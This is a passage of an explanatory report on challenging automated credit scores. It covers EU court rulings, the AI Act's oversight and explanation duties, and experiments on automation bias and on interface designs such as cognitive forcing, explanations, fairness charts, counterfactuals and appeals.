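Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

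A company can therefore no longer end the dispute by calling its method secret. But CK may never see the formula and has to rely on officials or judges to examine it for her. They may need an expert, as the Vienna court did.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

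Article 14 requires companies to design the high-risk systems they supply so that people can oversee them effectively. In Barot's summary, overseers must be able to detect errors, depart from the output and interrupt the system. Under the article, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. The duty is to make oversight possible, so a company would not necessarily breach it if an overseer accepted a wrong score.

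Article 86 gives people the right to have the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so a bank cannot avoid it by showing that an employee made the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

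The EU postponed many of these rules shortly before they were due to take effect, in European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The current dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) for credit, recruitment, education and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

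It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not change the article's start date, but the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that, for uses such as credit, these rules apply only from December 2027.

The Act's high-risk rules will cover a credit-scoring system already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old system without the new oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

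The European Parliament and Council also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough. They now have to support this understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that users of high-risk systems still face stricter requirements on competence and training, but these have also been postponed.

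### Whether people can do what oversight requires

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to resist it. Training did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even though they had taken a course on AI.

Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and others (2021) in which clinicians chose treatments for invented psychiatric patients. They did about as well with an AI's recommendations as without them, and worse than the AI would have done alone. When a recommendation was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who saw no recommendation. Clinicians more familiar with such systems followed fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. An overseer who has learned to be sceptical may therefore reject more advice without getting better at spotting errors.

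More overrides could make decisions worse, as they probably did for most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. A bank employee could make the same mistake by overriding an accurate score to prove her independence.

But people with other information can sometimes make up for a wrong score, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did. A bank employee who has an applicant's recent payslips is better able to do this than one who sees only the score. Barot favours having the overseer form her own opinion before seeing the system's suggestion, or having a third person settle disagreements. Article 14 is more likely to work if companies respond by redesigning the job than if they only add a warning about bias.

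### The cost of contesting a score

The right to contest also depends on people using it, and the two cases show how much persistence that can take. OQ waited more than five years between her complaint and the CJEU's ruling, after which her case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. CK won a final court order in 2019 over a contract worth €120 a year, but the CJEU did not settle what explanation the company owed her until February 2025. Most people would give up long before that or try another phone company.

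Neither judgment contains figures on how many people contest their scores. A low number could mean that most people accept the result, that they don't know a score was involved, or that they don't expect a challenge to be worthwhile. The number of successful appeals would also be hard to interpret, because the few people who appeal may have unusually strong cases.

Few people use the right to contest, but Article 22 can also protect those who don't. Because it is a prohibition, authorities can enforce it without waiting for each applicant to complain, and the ruling in OQ's case applies to other scores on which lenders draw strongly. But this protection depends on the authorities. The authority in Hesse had rejected OQ's complaint, and the city of Vienna had declined to enforce an order that CK had already won.

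## Designs that help people disagree with a forecast

The law can give a bank employee the power to overrule a credit score, but she also has to notice when the score is wrong. Researchers have tried to help people in her position by changing when they see advice, what explanation comes with it and how much work it takes to accept it. A good design leads people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. A loan applicant, by contrast, needs to find out what counted against her and reach someone who can change the result.

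### Deciding before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. A program can prompt people for their own answer first, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared these three steps with simpler designs that gave an AI's recommendation along with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. According to Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), the experiment had 199 participants, who chose ingredient substitutes in a nutrition task. People did about equally well with either kind of design when the AI was right, but those given a forcing step followed it significantly less often when it was wrong.

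Participants found the forcing steps more mentally demanding than the simpler designs, which they preferred and trusted more. A company that chose its interface based on user preference would probably choose one that led to more errors. The steps most helped people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought, so the people least inclined to check a forecast may gain the least.

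A weakness of showing advice only on request is that people may request it nearly every time, as unpaid participants did in the film-question experiments.

Later experiments support asking people to decide first, but they also show drawbacks. Romeo and Conti describe research by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's opinion first improved the doctors' accuracy but also made them more susceptible to its errors. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and could come to trust the AI too much when it agreed.

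Whether deciding first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose deciding first prevents 20 errors in every 100 cases where the AI is wrong, but causes 3 errors in every 100 where the AI is right, because doctors stick to their own mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, deciding first prevents 2 errors per 100 cases and causes 2.7. If the AI is wrong in 20 per cent, it prevents 4 and causes 2.4.

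It also takes time. Thirty extra seconds on each of 60 X-rays would add half an hour to a radiologist's day. People also need time after the advice appears. Cao and colleagues (2023), whose experiment is also in Romeo and Conti's review, tested 40 people and found that the AI's suggestion influenced them more when they had less time to make their final decision. People who had longer to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more.

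Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improve reliance on AI, but they cite only one study of it. The pathologists and the West Point cadets also decided first, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones, so deciding first does not remove the problem. The evidence also comes from experiments, so it doesn't show what happens when a radiologist must enter her own opinion every day for a year and can type anything to get to the next screen.

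### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Showing people an AI's reasons may not help them spot its mistakes. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make an AI more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Some explanations make automation bias worse.

One reason is that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining its content. Another is that an explanation can direct attention to the wrong place. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 92 radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis when the AI was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. This is weak evidence, because the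 overall differences between the groups were not significant.

Explanations can also be too hard or too simple. In a hiring experiment with 1,403 people, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations increased mental load and made the information harder to process. In the psychiatric-treatment experiment described earlier, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Offering a choice of formats may not solve this, since Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 41 participants four kinds of explanation for an AI that screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved their ability to detect its errors.

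### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which explanations do reduce overreliance. Romeo and Conti report that their 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the cost of engaging with an explanation against its benefit. In a simple version of this argument, a person checks the advice if

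chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI tells Priya which exit of a large maze is connected to the entrance. It is wrong one time in five, and catching an error is worth £5 to her, so a check is worth £1 on average. If she can check only by solving the maze herself, and she would pay £3 to avoid that work, she accepts the answer. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. She would pay only 20p to avoid that work, so she checks. The drawing helps because following a route is much easier than finding one. If the AI instead wrote that it had "analysed all the paths", she would still have to solve the maze to check its answer.

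Whether people check an AI's output also depends on how much an error would matter to them. Raees and Papangelis contrast misjudging the mood of a tweet with sending an unprofessional email to one's boss. People are less likely to accept an AI's draft unread when a mistake would embarrass them.

The easier explanations that helped in these results can be combined with the cognitive forcing that Buçinca and colleagues used, although Romeo and Conti see an apparent contradiction between the two sets of findings because cognitive forcing makes people work harder. Forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and a good explanation then makes the advice easier to test.

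It is harder to design an explanation that helps people check a risk score, because a loan officer cannot verify in advance whether an applicant will repay. If the explanation lists two missed payments, the officer can check whether they were missed and whether they were the applicant's, but not whether two missed payments predict a third. Explanations should therefore help people catch wrong records more than poor forecasts.

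### An experiment on transparency and trust

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined why explanations might backfire. With advice from an AI, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers had altered some of the AI's data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how each car's features had affected the AI's answer.

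On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. They then rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning (its "perceived transparency"), how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues divided the association between perceived transparency and switches to wrong answers into three parts:

total (0.173) = direct (−0.255) + through trust in the AI's competence (0.211) + through responsibility assigned to the AI (0.217)

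Overall, people who felt they understood the AI better switched to its wrong answers more often. They also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more of these switches. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better switched to wrong answers less often (the negative direct effect).

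The experiment doesn't establish this account, though it is plausible. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and they measured attitudes after participants had finished all 12 cars. Participants who had often gone along with the AI might have called it competent afterwards to justify doing so. The comparison between people with and without explanations is safer, and it gives little evidence of an effect. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, and in a sample of 200 people, a correlation below about 0.14 could easily be chance.

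### Responsibility and the need to give reasons

Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to justify a change to their first answer, but they did not test either measure. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), summarised by Romeo and Conti, 93 people selected job candidates using an AI's dashboard. Emphasising their responsibility did not significantly affect how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them that the AI could make errors led them to check more. People who checked more made more accurate decisions.

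The effect of accountability may depend on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Skitka and others in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for one part of the job, keeping a target centred, did not reduce these errors. A bank that wants its staff to question scores should therefore not judge them only by how many applications they process.

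It also matters which decision requires a reason. Kentucky's judges had to give one if they overrode a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that extensive demands for reasons make disagreement burdensome and turn the system's output into the default. Matschak proposes that people should instead have to justify giving up their own judgement. A bank could also ask for a short reason both for accepting a score and for overriding it, which would take more time but would not favour acceptance.

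### Reflection machines and defeaters

A reflection machine asks people questions about an automated recommendation. In the earlier example, a doctor's screen shows a low risk of sepsis for a woman who is confused and breathing fast. A reflection machine might ask him what else could explain her symptoms, or which facts about her the program may have missed, but it would not offer a second diagnosis.

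A defeater gives him a specific reason to doubt the output. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), who distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the basis of the output, such as a warning that the blood pressure reading is eleven hours old. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as a nurse's note about the woman's confusion displayed next to the word "low". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, because they show the contrary evidence to the person who might otherwise overlook or discount it.

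The doctor may answer a reflection machine's questions with the same few words each time, or ignore defeaters if there are too many. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge these risks and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user has said, which a language model could generate. They limit their proposal to decisions that leave at least some time for reflection.

They also think people are less likely to defer to the reflection machine itself, because it asks questions and does not state facts. But the choice of question can still steer someone. A doctor asked only about the woman's breathing may stop thinking about her confusion. Defeaters carry a further risk, because a program can display the nurse's note only if the nurse has written one. A doctor who gets used to seeing warnings may take the absence of one to mean that nothing contradicts the score, which would be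 an omission error.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case for these tools but do not test them. The research they cite suggests that such tools can encourage reflection and engagement, but a doctor can reflect on a wrong score and still accept it. The closest test among the studies already described is the follow-up to the Pakistan trial, in which physicians did better when they saw traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's recommendations. They also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, so the ratings may not explain all of the improvement.

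### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

An explanation can also warn people that an AI may be biased against a group. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans with no special expertise, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles the researchers had adapted from real criminal records in Florida. A denial counted as correct if the person in the original record later reoffended.

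Every participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, against which group, and how much each fact about the candidate contributed to the bias. The researchers made up both the charts and the recommendations, and the recommendations were right half of the time. The last row of this table was calculated for this report as a comparison.

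| | Alone | With AI | With AI and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.85% | 56.61% |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Parole denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
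| Gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The charts were meant to reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured by agreement with the AI. Agreement fell by 2.24 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.305). The result is compatible with a change between a fall of about 6.6 points and a rise of about 2.1. There was also little deference to reduce. The AI recommended parole for half of each type of candidate, so someone who ignored it completely would have agreed with it about 50 per cent of the time.

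Daish and colleagues instead emphasise that the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates was significantly smaller with the charts than when people decided alone. They measured the gap separately for each participant and ignored its direction, so that opposite biases would not cancel out. But with this method, gaps caused by luck also count as bias. Someone who decides alone sees four Black and four white candidates. If she is right about three of one group and two of the other, her gap is 25 percentage points. With 16 candidates in each group, luck produces much smaller gaps.

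The last row of the table shows the size of this effect. A person with no racial bias would have had an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions and 14 points over 32. The participants' gaps were no larger than this in any condition, so the apparent gain in fairness may come entirely from the larger number of decisions. This calculation suggests that the different numbers of decisions mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that they would not. A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

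The rise in correct denials is also hard to interpret because overall accuracy did not change. The percentage is an average of participants' individual percentages, which are unreliable for those who denied parole only once or twice in eight decisions.

The drawbacks of the charts are clearer. Participants found the system significantly less usable with the charts, and they correctly identified the amount of bias only 65 per cent of the time and its direction only 60 per cent of the time. The experiment measured lay people's decisions, so it provides no evidence about what parole boards would do or what would happen to prisoners.

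### Contestability from the start

The parole candidate may know that the AI has confused him with someone else, but a fairness chart gives him no way to say so, and he can't see the screen or speak to the person deciding. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contestable AI by Design* that people should be able to intervene in AI systems at every stage, from early design to everyday use. They used earlier research to build a framework of features and working practices that would make this possible.

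Whether people can contest a score can depend on which records were kept. Researchers could recalculate the faulty scores in Allegheny County because the correct records still existed. If a lender overwrites its data every month, nobody can later establish what data its model used on the day an applicant was refused. Designers of a scoring system should therefore identify at the outset the evidence a person could use to show that her score was wrong, and keep it.

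*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses from people and organisations to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. Respondents disagreed about what contestability required, but they saw it as a protection for individuals, similar to the right to challenge a human decision. This study describes attitudes and Alfrink's framework is a proposal, so neither measures whether people get wrong decisions reversed more often when a system is contestable.

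The organisation has to pay for storing old data and model versions and for staff to handle objections. Keeping more personal data for longer also creates a privacy risk for the people these records are meant to protect.

### Which change would reverse a refusal

Counterfactual explanations state how a different fact would have changed the result. They can help people find recourse, which is a change they can make to receive a different outcome, but finding recourse is different from showing that a score was wrong.

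Suppose a lender requires at least 50 points and calculates an applicant's score with this formula:

score = 70 + 2 × years in current job − 0.5 × debt as a percentage of annual income − 10 × missed payments in the last two years − loan requested in thousands of euros

Daniel wants to borrow €6,000. He earns €30,000 a year and owes €9,000, which is 30 per cent of his income. He has been in his job for one year and has one missed payment on record. His score is 70 + 2 − 15 − 10 − 6 = 41, so the lender refuses him. This table shows what would happen if he changed some of these facts and the others stayed the same:

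| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for €1,000 instead of €6,000 | 46 | Refused |
| Stay in the job for five more years | 51 | Accepted |
| Pay off €5,400 of debt | 50 | Accepted |
| Pay off €3,600 of debt and ask for €3,000 | 50 | Accepted |
| Have no missed payment on record | 51 | Accepted |

All four successful changes are true counterfactuals, but they are not equally useful. Daniel needs to borrow €6,000, so he probably doesn't have €5,400 to spare. The combined change may suit him better, but he wouldn't learn about it if the lender only reported changes to one fact at a time. Listing every possible combination would be too much to read, so the lender has to choose which changes to report, and its choice affects what Daniel does next.

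The last row could mean different things depending on whether Daniel missed the payment. If he did, he can wait until it is more than two years old. This is recourse, which treats the refusal as correct given his current circumstances and puts the burden of changing them on him. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, he should not have to change anything. His score should have been 51 when he applied, and the lender should correct the record and reconsider the loan now. A correction can also help him with other lenders who use the same record, whereas paying off debt to satisfy this formula might not.

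Daniel may also have missed the payment because he was in hospital. The record and the arithmetic are then both correct, but the score may still mislead a lender about whether he will repay. No counterfactual based on the formula can reveal this, because the formula doesn't include the reason for a missed payment. He needs to explain the reason to someone who is allowed to override the score.

He might object to the formula itself, arguing that ten points is too harsh a penalty for one missed payment. He cannot show this from his own case, because it would take data on how often people with one missed payment went on to repay. A regulator or consumer group might be able to get that data.

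Recourse can also make a score less accurate. If Daniel pays off €5,400 with a loan from his brother that does not appear on his record, his score rises to 50 although he owes as much as before. If many applicants do this, recorded debt predicts repayment less accurately. Paying off the debt with his own savings, by contrast, may make him a safer borrower. A lender that recommends a change should therefore have evidence that the change reduces the risk as well as raising the score. It should also say how long the offer stands, since it could change its formula while Daniel spends a year reducing his debt.

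Naiseh's chemotherapy experiment included counterfactuals among its four kinds of explanation, but it tested whether the people using the AI could detect its errors. To measure how counterfactuals affect applicants' outcomes, researchers could randomly give some refused applicants a counterfactual explanation and others a standard refusal letter, then compare how many corrected a record, how many later received a loan and how many repaid it. They would also need to check whether the explanation discouraged people, since learning a forecast about oneself can change behaviour by itself.

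### Appeals to someone who can reverse the decision

Daniel's explanation about the hospital is useful in an appeal only if the employee who hears it can approve the loan, rather than just run the same formula again. She also needs to know roughly how the score was calculated to tell whether it already takes his illness into account.

The person reviewing an appeal can show automation bias too. If she opens the file and sees "41, refused", she may look for reasons to confirm it. The experiments on the order of advice suggest that she should read Daniel's evidence and write down her own view before she sees the score. This would take longer, but there are far fewer appeals than applications.

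A loan reviewer's incentives also matter. Like a judge deciding on bail, she is likely to be blamed only for being too lenient. If a lender judges reviewers only by their bad loans, it encourages them to uphold refusals, even if they have full authority to reverse them.

Appeals also help only the people who make them. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year. If 5 per cent of them appeal and 60 per cent of those succeed, appeals correct 30 of the errors, and they would correct only 50 even if every appeal succeeded.

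The lender could correct more errors by reviewing some refusals without waiting for an appeal. Suppose 3,000 refused applicants scored within ten points of the cut-off, including 400 of the 1,000 who were wrongly refused. If reviewers looked at all 3,000 and recognised 40 per cent of the errors, they would correct 160, over five times as many as appeals did. At ten minutes a file, this would take 500 hours. If the reviewers also wrongly approved 5 per cent of the other 2,600, they would make 130 new errors, compared with the 160 they corrected. Reviewing refusals without an appeal is worthwhile only if reviewers have information that the score lacks, so the lender would have to ask applicants for it first.

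Successful appeals can also help a lender test its model, because the lender can see whether some of the people it first refused go on to repay. If applicants who missed a payment because of illness usually repay, the lender has a reason to change how it treats them, including those who never appealed. The evidence would be imperfect, because reviewers would have approved the applicants with the most convincing explanations. The lender would also have to record why it granted each appeal, since a note of only "refusal reversed" would not show which kinds of applicants the model had misjudged.
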